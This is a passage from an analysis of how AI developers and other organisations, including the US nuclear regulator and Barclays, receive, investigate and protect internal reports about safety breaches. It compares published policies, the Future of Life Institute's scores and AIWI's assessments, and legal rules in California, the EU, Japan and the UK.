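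There is a good case for this design. An investigation implies that somebody did something wrong, and a colleague who feels accused may defend the test instead of explaining it. The researcher may also be more willing to raise a doubt if it does not put a colleague under investigation. Compliance often needs little technical knowledge to check who made a decision and what they had read.

That check could catch some serious failures. The presidential commission on the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster found that the officials who decided to launch did not know that the contractor had at first recommended in writing against launching in such cold weather. If a researcher's analysis of the 200-question test never got past a middle manager, OpenAI's review should discover this and give the analysis to the people who approved the release.

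The check is much weaker when the right people had the information but still made a bad decision. The head of safety who approved the reckless release had the authority to do so and had heard the researcher's estimate. Compliance could correctly find that the process was followed and close the case without anyone else considering whether the release was too dangerous.

Compliance would also need technical expertise. The dispute is about whether the results of the 200-question test gave the head of safety sufficient information, so Compliance can't answer its question without deciding whether the test was any good. For that, it would have to rely on the subject-matter experts. AIWI points out that the policy doesn't make clear whether these experts come from inside or outside the company. OpenAI confirms that there are no conflicts of interest before it assigns a misconduct case, but its description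 of the safety route does not include this step, so the expert who reviews the test could be the person who designed it.

The choice between the two routes can also depend on intent. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework as an example of an AI Safety Concern, but classes intentional violations of its AI safety policies as Misconduct. An employee who discovers a skipped test usually cannot know whether the team skipped it on purpose. If Compliance treats the report as a safety concern, it may never look for evidence of intent, because that would take an investigation. It would be safer to treat any apparent breach of the framework as possible misconduct until someone has ruled out intent.

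In Europe, OpenAI may have to do more than its policy describes. The policy's European appendix names Compliance as the impartial function that oversees follow-up. Under the European Union directive, follow-up includes assessing whether the allegations are accurate. If an engineer in Dublin reports that a weak test infringes the AI Act, Compliance could not assess whether the engineer is correct just by confirming that the right people approved the test.

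Asking who decided and what they knew is a sensible way to begin, but asking only that gives too much weight to the authority of the people whose judgement the report challenges. AIWI also found no information about appeals in the policy, so a researcher who disagrees with Compliance's answer has no stated next step inside the company.

### How the US nuclear regulator handles technical dissent

At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, an employee who thinks one of the agency's established technical, legal or policy positions is wrong can file a differing professional opinion. The NRC, like OpenAI, handles such disputes separately from misconduct, which goes to the NRC's Inspector General, but it also has a formal procedure for reviewing the merits of the dispute, which OpenAI lacks. The details below come from an NRC directive (NRC, 2023);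 the agency revised the programme in March 2026.

The employee normally has to discuss the disagreement with managers first. If that fails, the employee files a written statement that identifies the NRC's position, explains the objection and its importance for safety, and proposes alternatives. A programme manager screens the statement and may try to arrange a quick settlement. The NRC does not accept anonymous statements, but an employee can ask a manager or the programme manager to file one on their behalf and relay messages.

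A panel then reviews the dispute. It normally has three members, one of them chosen from a list of names the employee may submit. The chair is a senior executive or senior-level adviser, usually from outside the office that will decide the case, and can never be the employee's supervisor or the supervisor's boss. Panel members should have relevant expertise and no authority over the employee. As far as possible, they should not have helped form the disputed position. Only the NRC's most senior staff official, the Executive Director for Operations, can approve exceptions.

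The panel and the employee agree on a written summary of the issues, which makes it harder to answer a weaker version of the employee's objection. The panel may interview staff and consult outside experts, such as scientists at a national laboratory. It should not consider the employee's qualifications or possible motives.

The panel writes a report with recommendations, but the head of the office that produced the disputed document, or a deputy, normally makes the decision and gives written reasons. The employee can appeal to the Executive Director, or to the commissioners if the office answers directly to them. Whoever hears the appeal does not have to appoint a new panel. Contractors can file an opinion but cannot appeal.

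| Stage | NRC's 2023 target, in business days |
|---|---|
| Screening | 10 |
| Attempt at a quick settlement | 10 |
| Choosing the panel | 10 |
| Panel's report | 75 |
| Decision | 30 |
| Total before any appeal | 135 |
| Time to file an appeal | 15 |
| Appeal, from filing to decision | 77 |

An employee who appealed could therefore wait 227 business days, or more than ten months, even if everyone met their targets.

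In this process, a panel of fairly independent experts reviews the concern, but the decision stays with a manager who may be defending their own office's work. This has the advantage of keeping one person accountable, but it limits what the panel's independence can achieve. The main check on the manager is that the employee should receive a copy of the panel's report, so a manager who rejects the recommendations has to justify this to someone who has read them. The employee can also ask the NRC to consider publishing the file.

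Panels of colleagues can be blunt about flaws in their organisation's work. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making* describes a case in which the NRC had approved a 21-day outage of a reactor's emergency diesel generator. The panel found that the staff's safety evaluation contained too little documentation to show the basis for several key judgements, including the 21-day limit. An AI developer would learn something valuable if three of its own researchers reached the same finding about a test report.

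If a developer copied the NRC's arrangement exactly, the head of evaluations would decide whether the 200-question test was adequate, and the chief executive would hear the appeal. It would be better to send the appeal to the board's safety committee. A developer might also need an outsider on the panel, because its employees may own shares that rise in value when a model launches, whereas NRC staff do not profit in this way from approving a reactor.

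### What reviews of the NRC's process found

The NRC's process was flawed at first, and a special panel that reviewed it for the agency (2002) recommended adding an appeal, appointing an agency-wide programme manager and reducing the fear of retaliation.

The most favourable evidence comes from an assessment by the NRC (2014). It surveyed 12 people who had filed opinions and still worked at the agency, and nine replied. All nine said management had heard their views, and eight said the panel was sufficiently knowledgeable, independent, impartial, timely and thorough. This suggests that a panel of colleagues can satisfy the person who disagrees. But nine is a very small sample, and the survey excluded people who had left the agency, some perhaps because of how it had treated them.

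Employees' fear for their careers has been harder to fix than the panel's composition. The NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) includes the agency's own study of reprisal against dissenters. In a 2015 staff survey, about 62% of employees were willing to file a differing opinion or use a related process for objecting to draft documents. About a third believed that these processes harmed careers, and about half did not know whether they did. Of the roughly 15% who were unwilling to use them, 82% gave fear of negative consequences as the reason. The study found no conclusive evidence of pervasive reprisal.

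Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, reads the same study much more critically. Lochbaum, who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, obtained a page the NRC had partly blacked out. In a 2016 survey of people who had filed differing opinions, 100% of respondents reported a negative consequence, though Lochbaum concedes that there may have been only one respondent.

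In one survey on the related process, three quarters of participants reported poor performance reviews after objecting to a draft, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). Only 32% said that managers had fully considered their views before deciding. These are the objectors' own accounts, and some may have received poor reviews for other reasons. In 2010, the NRC's Inspector General found several people whose ratings fell immediately after they objected, but could not show that the objections were the cause. An AI developer that checks whistleblowers' pay and ratings for signs of retaliation should therefore do the same for people who dissent on technical questions.

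For *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, Harrison (2018) collected more than 400 concerns about the two processes from interviews, written comments and an earlier assessment. Dissenters worried mainly about the processes' effectiveness, and decision-makers about their efficiency. Some of the concerns were about reviewers' independence and objectivity. Harrison recommended matching the effort spent on a dispute to its importance, without making disputes harder to file, and using someone with an ombudsman's skills to prevent and resolve conflicts.

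The 2026 revision mostly addresses the decision-makers' complaint. The NRC now aims to resolve a differing professional opinion in 11 to 21 business days instead of 135, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Staff rank each dispute by safety importance and check whether the agency has already dealt with it, and reviewers put aside their other work. Mike King, the Executive Director for Operations, said the changes would not make reviews less thorough.

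It is too early to know whether a panel can properly examine an established position in three weeks. Two pilots took an average of 7.5 business days, but both concerned objections to drafts, which had taken 59 days under the old process. The two processes together handle only about ten cases a year, so good evidence will take time to accumulate.

AI developers need a timetable closer to the new one than the old. After 135 business days, customers would have been using the model for half a year, and the developer might already have replaced it. But somebody has to make a technical judgement to rank disputes by importance, before the experts have looked at the case. If the head of evaluations could rank the complaint about the 200-question test as minor, the fast procedure would offer little protection. The researcher should at least be able to challenge the ranking.

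### Third Opinion

A researcher may not be sure whether a concern is worth reporting. Asking colleagues could reveal the concern to the people it is about, and asking a friend at another company could breach a confidentiality agreement. OAISIS's *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (2024) describes a service for people in this position. AIWI, led by OAISIS co-founder Karl Koch, now offers the service to insiders.

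Third Opinion lets people at an AI developer put questions to independent experts anonymously, through a secure online platform. They help choose the experts and ask about their concern without revealing confidential information. The researcher in the example might ask how much a model's refusals reveal about the knowledge it contains. An expert could answer without learning which company or model was involved.

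The ban on confidential details protects the researcher, but it also prevents the expert from judging whether this particular test was sound, which would require seeing the questions, the results and any other tests the team ran. The expert can still explain why refusals are usually weak evidence, so the service is best suited to general questions about methods. It could stop a researcher from filing a report based on a misunderstanding, or give a junior employee the confidence to challenge a senior one.

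A supportive opinion might also help a covered employee in California show "reasonable cause" for a belief, which SB 53 requires for protection from retaliation. But to use the opinion as evidence, the employee would have to disclose having discussed the matter with outsiders, and the company might dispute whether the question was as general as it seemed. Consulting Third Opinion, like consulting an ombudsperson who only listens and advises, does not inform the company, so a researcher who receives a worrying answer still has to report the concern.

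## What AI developers' published policies provide

Among leading AI developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic have published policies on handling internal reports, and Anthropic's covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral have disclosed only some details of how they handle such reports.

These policies ought to work at least for a report that doesn't accuse a top leader. Suppose the engineer's report about the outdated test results blames the leader of the evaluation team and nobody more senior.

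### OpenAI's route for misconduct

OpenAI published its first whistleblowing policy in October 2024, a few months after insiders complained that its confidentiality agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before talking to regulators. OpenAI denied ever trying to stop such disclosures. The three-page policy sent reports through the legal team. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised this arrangement as a major conflict of interest.

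The current version, dated 12 January 2026, gives Compliance the central role. The engineer can tell a manager, Compliance, human resources, Legal or the security investigators, or use the Integrity Line, a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. OpenAI opened it in April 2024, and Compliance manages it. Anyone who hears about possible misconduct and can't resolve it should pass it on.

OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days. It then confirms that there are no conflicts of interest and assigns the case, usually to Compliance, Employee Relations, Security or a team called Security Legal. The investigator gathers documents, interviews people and tries to determine whether anyone broke the law or a company policy. If the allegation is serious, OpenAI may also notify the board's Audit Committee.

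Up to this point, the process handles the engineer's report reasonably well. But the investigator then discusses the findings with colleagues such as human resources, and reports to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome and any discipline. Here that manager is presumably the team leader's boss, who may have set the launch date that led the team to reuse its old results. OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before it assigns the case, and the policy does not extend that check to this manager.

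It makes sense to involve the manager, because an investigator can't normally discipline someone else's employee and somebody with authority over the team has to make sure it reruns the tests. "Alignment" might also mean only consultation. But if it means agreement, a manager who wants to protect the launch can bargain over the result of an investigation that was impartial until then. OpenAI could fix this by letting the investigator decide whether the published results were wrong before the manager hears about the case. The manager would then decide only what to do about the team leader.

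The same problem affects European staff, for whom Compliance is the designated impartial function. The policy's European appendix adds nothing to make Compliance more impartial and leaves the manager's role unchanged. Under the European Union directive, follow-up includes the company's response to a report, so an engineer in Dublin could argue that a manager who helps choose the response must also be impartial.

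OpenAI promises the engineer an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. For some types of reports, including those about retaliation and harassment, it may also ask about retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing the case, but that would miss a bad performance review eight months later.

The policy protects the people who handle reports more than the directive does. It prohibits retaliation against anyone for participating in an investigation, which would include the investigator.

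It is less clear who is in charge of whistleblowing. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, surveyed AI developers for its report card on them, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). OpenAI answered that the board, the compliance and legal department, and human resources had primary responsibility for the whistleblowing function. If all three do, an engineer whose case has stalled may not know which of them is responsible for the delay.

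OpenAI also told the institute that its whistleblowing function can hire outside experts without approval. But in answer to a later question about how the function gets technical expertise, OpenAI selected only the authority to consult experts inside the company, not a budget for outside ones. The function may have a power it doesn't use. Neither the power nor the budget appears in the published policy.

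### Anthropic's policy and its revision

Anthropic promised staff in an earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that they could anonymously notify the Responsible Scaling Officer of possible breaches. It kept this arrangement in the reporting policy it published much later, in December 2025, when the officer was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer.

Anthropic (2026) released a revised version to staff in February 2026 and to the public on 24 March. The officer still receives reports by default, but an Integrity and Compliance team now assists, and the board receives quarterly updates. The revision also adds reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

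The team's involvement is an improvement if it sees every report on arrival and can object when the officer wants to close one, but it would help much less if the officer chose which reports to share. The updates have the same weakness, because directors can only ask about cases that appear in them.

Informal inquiries should help the engineer, who may not know whether the Responsible Scaling Policy requires tests on the exact version that customers receive. But if the engineer is wrongly told that the earlier version was close enough, they will probably never file a report, and the board may never learn that anyone asked. Anthropic could reduce this risk by recording each inquiry and its answer, without the name of the person who asked.

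Anthropic issued versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 of its safety framework between April and May, and version 3.4 of the framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. Anthropic's public log up to late May lists no further revision of the reporting policy.

The published policy's narrow scope is a bigger limitation. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that a separate internal policy broadly covers violations of law, company policies and company standards. Anthropic has not published that policy, so outsiders can't see who receives reports made under it.

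This could matter even for safety reports, because Anthropic has two safety frameworks: the Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary, and the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to comply with SB 53. Anthropic's transparency page (Anthropic, 2026) describes its anonymous channel as a way to report violations of Responsible Scaling Policy commitments. The compliance framework also covers other risks, including cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. If the engineer's outdated tests measured whether the model could help hackers, the report might fall under the unpublished policy. The public would then not know who receives reports about Anthropic's legal duties, only who receives those about its voluntary commitments.

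### Can the Responsible Scaling Officer judge a breach of the policy?

The argument for sending reports to the Responsible Scaling Officer is that the officer has the relevant expertise and authority. The Responsible Scaling Policy is hard to interpret, even for careful readers. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic had to clarify a threshold because its wording about AI doubling the rate of progress could mean two different things. A compliance officer who received a report about that threshold would probably have to ask the Responsible Scaling Officer what it meant. Sending the report directly to the Responsible Scaling Officer seems quicker, especially if somebody needs to stop a release that day.

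The officer will often be on the engineer's side, too, because someone whose job is to make the policy work has good reason to want to know that a team is ignoring it. If the evaluation team reused old results without telling anyone, it deceived the officer as well as the public.

These arguments are good when the report is about a team that disobeyed the officer, but they fail when the officer approved what the team did, perhaps by telling the team leader in May that the old results were good enough. The engineer can't know about that conversation, so a rule that diverts only reports naming the officer would not divert this one.

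In October 2024, Anthropic published a review of its first year under the policy. It reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and that some evaluations lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. The second problem is more serious, and a recipient without technical training would probably have missed it.

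But Anthropic also assessed the failings itself, and concluded that they posed minimal risk. It dealt with the missed deadline partly by extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the evaluations worse. That may well have been right, but the people who have to meet a deadline are badly placed to judge whether missing it was harmless and whether the next one should be later.

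Anthropic could let the officer act on a report immediately but have someone else decide whether a breach occurred. The company already applies a similar principle to its Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. Since April 2026, the trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors has been able to request outside review of these reports and to approve the reviewers. The same reviewers could examine a disputed breach.

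### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Mistral

Google's code of conduct lists several ways to raise concerns and prohibits retaliation, but Google has not published a full whistleblowing policy. It gave more detail in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, where it claimed to have AI experts within the whistleblowing function and a budget for hiring outside experts without management's approval. It also claimed to acknowledge reports within seven days, give a final outcome within 90, and let reporters escalate the case if it missed these deadlines. In 2026 it reported no changes.

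If this is accurate, the engineer would be better off at Google than at OpenAI in some respects. But an employee can't hold Google to a survey answer as easily as to a published policy. AIWI's *AI Companies* also cites an evaluation of whistleblowing systems at more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that ranked Google among the bottom three.

Meta makes its Whistleblower and Complaint Policy available to staff and summarises it in a public code of conduct. It is also developing a protocol for reports that it has broken its safety framework, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, or that its activities pose a catastrophic risk. Employees could report confidentially or anonymously, and all reports would ultimately go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk.

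Meta's arrangement, in which the engineer's report goes to the Chief AI Officer, may be the weakest of those disclosed on impartiality. A chief AI officer is normally responsible for building the models, and so has more to lose from a delayed launch than an executive whose main job is safety. Sending the report to the Chief AI Officer makes sense as a warning, but much less sense if the same person also decides whether the report is right. Who makes that decision is unclear from Meta's description.

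xAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it had an unpublished policy overseen by its compliance or legal department. Employees could report to the legal department, human resources, a manager or a public authority. The only concerns that xAI listed as explicitly covered were violations of law, so a breach of its own safety framework might not count. The engineer would need to argue that publishing the wrong test results was illegal, and the recipient could be a lawyer whose client is xAI.

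Mistral says it has a formal whistleblower policy and an anonymous channel, but does not say who reads the reports. It is a French company with more than 50 workers, so the directive's requirement of an impartial person or department applies to it through French law. Its staff may therefore have better protection than its public statements suggest.

The Future of Life Institute does not grade Microsoft, but mentions Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens as companies that are highly transparent about internal whistleblowing and publish annual statistics. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish such statistics. However, company-wide statistics would not show who handles a report about a model, and at a company as large as Microsoft, very few reports are likely to be about models.

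### The recipients' conflicts of interest

The table applies three of the four kinds of conflict to the engineer's report about the evaluation team's leader.

| Developer and recipient | Earlier involvement in the matter | Hierarchical tie to the team leader | Lawyer's duty to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Compliance | Unlikely, unless it advised on the tests | Probably none, but the manager who agrees the outcome has one | Limited, though lawyers investigate some cases |
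| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer | Likely | Possible, if the team answers to the officer | None |
| Google: several recipients | Depends on the recipient | Depends on the recipient | Applies if Legal takes the case |
| Meta (planned): Chief AI Officer and two others | Likely for the Chief AI Officer | Likely for the Chief AI Officer | None for the Chief AI Officer |
| xAI: Legal, human resources or a manager | Likely for a manager | Certain for the team leader's own manager | Applies if Legal takes the case |

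The fourth kind of conflict, a financial stake, probably affects all of them. OpenAI's policy sets no limit on what a recipient may own. The conflict is likely to be largest at Anthropic if the officer is a co-founder, because founders usually hold far more shares than compliance officers do.

OpenAI's default recipient therefore looks more impartial than Anthropic's for an ordinary report, but Anthropic's is much better placed to understand the problem and act on it.

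### The Future of Life Institute's scores

The Future of Life Institute has scored the companies' whistleblowing policies twice. The first scores, published in December 2025 in its *AI Safety Index* (2025), date from November, before both Anthropic's published policy and OpenAI's revision. The second set, published in July 2026, uses evidence up to 3 June and covers both.

Each company gets a mark from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria. The institute derived these from the EU directive, ISO 37002 and International Chamber of Commerce guidelines, with some additions for AI. The two most relevant criteria here are a "designated impartial receiver" and an appeal process. The receiver must be a "provably independent person or department", ideally attached to the board. The appeal process must give people a formal right to take the outcome to an independent body or a board committee.

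| Developer | Impartial receiver, November 2025 | Impartial receiver, July 2026 | Appeal, November 2025 | Appeal, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Google | 6 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Meta | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Alibaba | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek and Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | Not scored | 0 | Not scored | 0 |

The score changes do not reliably show that OpenAI's recipient became much less impartial in 2026 or that Google's became more so. OpenAI's score halved after the company moved the central role from lawyers to Compliance, which on its face should have raised the score. Google's rose by two points, and its appeal score by five, although Google reported no changes. xAI's rose by one even though the institute was still relying on xAI's answers from 2025.

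Scores can therefore move by several points without any known change in the policy. Anthropic's rise from 4 to 5 is too small to show that its revision made the recipient more impartial. A stricter reading of the criterion might explain the falls at OpenAI and Meta, but it wouldn't explain the rises at Google and xAI. The institute's table gives no reasons for individual scores, so readers can't check why they changed.

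Some of the scores look wrong. In 2026, OpenAI received 0 for anonymous two-way reporting, down from 10, although its policy explicitly lets Compliance exchange messages with anonymous reporters. Google received 0 for acknowledging reports within seven days, although it told the institute that it does so.

The institute also gives 0 when it has no information. Mistral's 0 for an impartial receiver means the institute found nothing to assess, but Mistral may well have appointed one. Companies that answer the survey have an advantage because the institute counts their answers as evidence. Meta was the only one of five US companies that had not answered by December 2025, according to Fortune (2025). It answered in 2026, and its average across all criteria rose from 2.2 to 4.7. Part of that rise may just reflect better disclosure.

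A separate panel of seven experts gives letter grades for governance and accountability as a whole, including whistleblowing. Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C-. Readers can infer little from these grades about the recipients of safety reports, because the grades also reflect each company's structure and legal mandate.

Only Google received any points for an appeal process in either edition. If a manager or officer with a stake in the outcome wrongly closes an engineer's report at OpenAI or Anthropic, the engineer has no formal appeal that the institute could find. The choice of who receives a report first is therefore more important.

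### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's assessments

AIWI started a campaign in July 2025 to persuade developers to publish their whistleblowing policies. It places companies at level 0 if they disclose only that they have a policy, level 1 if they publish the policy, and level 2 if they also publish evidence of how well it works, such as the number of reports, their outcomes and retaliation complaints. Of the six companies it tracked, only OpenAI and Anthropic had reached level 1 by the end of 2025, and none had reached level 2.

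AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that an AI company, which he declined to name, had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not answer Transformer's questions about whether they would publish their policies.

In January 2026, AIWI judged that OpenAI's revised policy at least partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. AIWI had sent OpenAI the recommendations privately, but OpenAI replied that it was already rewriting the policy. Wim Vandekerckhove, a professor of business ethics who convened the group that developed ISO 37002, was one of the experts who contributed to AIWI's analysis of the 2024 policy.

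AIWI also checked the revision against SB 53. The policy does not commit OpenAI to monthly updates, quarterly reports to officers and directors, or annual notices to employees about their rights. OpenAI has to do these things whether or not the policy mentions them, and may already do so. But an engineer who reads only the policy will expect one update within 30 days and may not realise that the law requires another the following month. OpenAI does let all its staff use the anonymous channel, whereas SB 53 gives that right only to covered employees.

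AIWI called this assessment preliminary and planned a fuller one. It was even more tentative about Anthropic's December policy. It praised Anthropic for publishing without pressure from a regulator or a scandal, but wanted to clarify how the policy related to the company's unpublished ones before judging its quality.

The Future of Life Institute supports AIWI's campaign, and AIWI used the institute's data to check OpenAI's claims, so their assessments are not entirely independent. Even so, AIWI called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive of any leading developer, while the institute gave it a slightly lower average in July than Anthropic's or Google's. They differ partly because AIWI values publication, while the institute gives credit for survey answers about documents that nobody outside the company can read.

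### What a policy cannot show about practice

A policy shows what a company has told its staff to expect, but it is weak evidence of what happens to them. AIWI warns that internal policies don't give employees rights they can enforce in court unless the policies explicitly grant them, and most US technology workers have contracts that let the company dismiss them at any time. If OpenAI ignored its own conflict check, the engineer might have no claim unless OpenAI had also broken a law.

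A company's practices can also undermine its policy in ways its text doesn't show. At least one former insider quoted by AIWI said that managers automatically learned when the insider had taken training on the company's whistleblowing process. An engineer who took the training to learn how to report a manager would therefore have alerted that manager.

A company's reputation can differ sharply from the score its policy receives. In a 2026 report, the Future of Life Institute gave Meta full marks for explicitly prohibiting retaliation. The same report describes how Meta enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir and faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Because the dispute is about a book, it does not prove that Meta would punish an employee for an internal report. But employees deciding whether to trust the person who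 receives reports will probably remember the dispute better than the policy.

The institute found no public record of whistleblowing or retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, but the absence of such disputes is just as hard to interpret. It could mean that these companies resolve concerns well, that staff are afraid to raise them, or that journalists have covered the companies less.

It would help if AI developers published the results of their reporting policies. In a study of 70 Dutch companies cited by AIWI, 54% published statistics about whistleblowing cases. Anthropic has promised to monitor compliance with its reporting policy through internal and external reviews, which AIWI considers a first among leading developers, but it has not committed to publishing the findings.

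Statistics alone would not show whether a recipient is impartial, especially when there are few cases. If Anthropic disclosed that the Responsible Scaling Officer had received six reports in a year and upheld none, all six might have been misunderstandings, or the officer might have been protecting earlier decisions. Somebody who had no part in those decisions would have to read the six files to find out which.

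## Reports about executives

Suppose the evidence about the outdated safety tests points to the chief executive instead of the leader of the evaluation team. The compliance officer who receives the engineer's report may have no history with anyone involved and fully intend to be fair. That would be enough in most cases, but not in this one, because the chief executive can dismiss the head of compliance, who can dismiss the officer.

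Giving the case to another of the company's investigators changes little, because they also work for the chief executive. An outside law firm doesn't work for the chief executive, but at many companies the chief financial officer or the general counsel approves its bill. Suppose the firm needs $300,000 to examine the test records and interview 30 people, and the chief financial officer approves $40,000. The firm can then interview only four people, even though nobody has told it to protect the chief executive.

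A chief executive can interfere with an investigation without meaning to. They may routinely see legal bills and lists of open investigations, and a friendly question about how a case is going could frighten the officer handling it.

Reports about other executives are easier to handle, as long as the chief executive had no part in the matter. If the report is about the head of research, the chief executive can receive it, then order and pay for an investigation. But chief executives usually take part in decisions to release major models, so a report about the head of research may turn out to be about both of them.

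### Conditions for an alternative recipient

An alternative recipient for a report about an executive has to meet four conditions:

1. The report does not name them, and nothing in the evidence suggests that they took part.
2. They do not work under the executive it names.
3. They have no close personal tie to that executive.
4. They have power over that executive, including the power to demand documents and reverse decisions.

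The second and fourth conditions are easy to confuse. If a report is about the head of research, the head of sales meets the second condition because they don't work under that person, but fails the fourth because they can't make that person hand over anything. An outside law firm can meet the first three conditions but fails the fourth unless the board gives it some authority. If the report is about the chief executive, the second condition rules out every employee and the fourth rules out most outsiders, which leaves the board of directors. A single director normally can't dismiss a chief executive, but can take the matter to the people who can.

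Personal ties are the hardest to define, especially at young companies whose founders have known each other for years. Anthropic wrote a definition for the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports that could also serve here, although its safety framework does not apply it to the people who receive employees' reports. Neither the reviewers nor anyone above them in their own organisation may have a family or romantic relationship, or share a home, with anyone at Anthropic. The definition leaves out old friendships, which can sway people just as much.

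The investigator and whoever approves the investigator's budget should also meet the first three conditions. They can rely on the recipient for the power they need.

If the compliance officer opens every report and then forwards those about executives, the officer could warn the accused executive. It would be safer to let workers choose the alternative recipient when they submit a report, so that the hotline software never shows it to the officer. But a worker may not know that an executive ordered the reported conduct, so the officer also needs standing permission to send cases to the alternative recipient.

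### What the accused executive may know

An accused executive should not see the report or learn who wrote it, but must still have a chance to answer it. The European Union directive protects the identity of whoever wrote the report, and gives the accused person the right to be heard and to see their file. It allows the writer's identity to be disclosed where the law requires it and disclosure is necessary and proportionate, for example to safeguard the accused person's defence.

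The two principles conflict less often in safety reports than one might expect, because much of the evidence is in company records. An investigator who has the test logs can ask the chief executive, "Did you know on 9 June that these results came from the earlier version?" The chief executive can answer fully without reading the engineer's report.

An accusation that rests on a private conversation is harder to investigate. If the engineer is the only person who heard the chief executive say "use the old results", any fair question about that remark will identify the engineer. The investigator should first look for evidence that would make the question unnecessary, such as messages sent the same day. If there is none, the investigator should explain the problem to the engineer before asking the chief executive anything. The engineer may then decide the risk is too great, and the investigator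 may have to close that part of the case.

The investigator should copy the relevant records before the executive hears of the case, and could ask for the records of three launches instead of one so that the staff who retrieve them can't tell which launch is in question. But the executive should get to respond before anyone decides what happened. An investigator who has heard only one side may mistake a sensible decision for misconduct, for instance if the chief executive had seen newer results that the engineer didn't know about.

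### California, Japan and the United Kingdom

Under California's SB 53, the duty to share reports with officers and directors every quarter has an exception for accused executives. According to the text on FindLaw, if a covered employee has "alleged wrongdoing by an officer or director", the duty "shall not apply with respect to that officer or director".

The exception lets the company keep the report from the accused executive but does not provide another recipient. If the chief executive is the accused, the general counsel and the head of product still receive the report if they are officers, and either could tell the chief executive about it. Read literally, the exception does not prohibit the company from showing the report to the accused, because it only removes the duty to do so.

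Whether the chief executive receives a report also depends on what the employee wrote. A report that accuses nobody will still reach the chief executive in the next quarterly file, even if the chief executive ordered the conduct it describes. The law therefore gives employees a reason to make accusations early. This is unfortunate because a careful engineer would rather describe the facts and let someone else work out who was responsible.

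Japan's Whistleblower Protection Act obliges organisations with more than 300 employees to have a system for internal reports. Government guidelines issued under the Act in 2021 require these organisations to take measures to keep the handling of reports independent of the head of the organisation and other senior executives in cases that involve them. Organisations must also keep anyone involved in a case from taking part in receiving the report, investigating it or correcting the problem.

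The guidelines let each organisation choose its method. The government's commentary on them suggests having the channel also report to outside directors or the company's auditors, or placing it outside the company. An organisation could follow the first suggestion and still leave its chief executive in charge of the compliance department's pay, so the rule's effectiveness depends on the measures chosen. The rule does at least require a company to consider reports about its chief executive before one arrives, which neither SB 53 nor Article 9 of the directive explicitly does.

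Since March 2016, the United Kingdom's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has required large banks and insurers to appoint a "whistleblowers' champion". The champion is responsible for overseeing the integrity, independence and effectiveness of the firm's whistleblowing arrangements, including the protection of people who report. The FCA expects the champion to be a non-executive director (a board member with no management job) and to have enough authority, information and resources for the role, including access to independent legal advice.

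A champion would often meet the conditions for receiving a report about a chief executive, but the role does not require them to handle reports day to day. An employee at a British bank might therefore know that a champion exists but have no way to send them a report. An AI developer that adopts this role should publish the champion's contact details.

### Barclays

In June 2016, three months after the British rule took effect, a Barclays board member received an anonymous letter about a senior employee the bank had recently hired. Some of the allegations concerned the chief executive, Jes Staley, who had worked with the employee at another bank.

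Staley received a copy of the letter and asked the bank's security department to find out who had written it. Colleagues told him this was inappropriate, and the search stopped. In July he mistakenly came to believe he had clearance and asked again. The security staff got help from a US law enforcement agency but failed to identify the author.

In May 2018, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which also supervises British banks, fined Staley a total of £642,430. They found that he had failed to act with due skill, care and diligence. They concluded that he had a conflict of interest and should have kept his distance from the investigation. Barclays also cut his bonus by £500,000, but he kept his job. That December, New York's financial regulator fined the bank $15 million over weaknesses in governance, controls and culture that had allowed him to intervene.

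The letter's author had sent it to a director, who did not work for Staley. That protection failed when the letter reached Staley, because he could order the bank's security team to trace it. An AI developer's security team could probably trace a report more easily, using records such as logs of who opened which test results. A company that gives its staff an alternative recipient should also forbid the security team from searching for an author at an executive's request, and tell the team which director to call if an executive asks.

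The regulators did not find that Staley had acted dishonestly, so the case suggests that a chief executive can endanger a whistleblower through poor judgement alone. Colleagues who knew the rules objected, but this stopped him for only a few weeks.

### The complaints to OpenAI's board in 2023

The most prominent complaints about an AI executive reached the right people but still went badly. In the autumn of 2023, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its six directors, sent the board's three independent directors a 52-page memo about the chief executive, Sam Altman. In it, he accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He testified in a lawsuit in October 2025 that most of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

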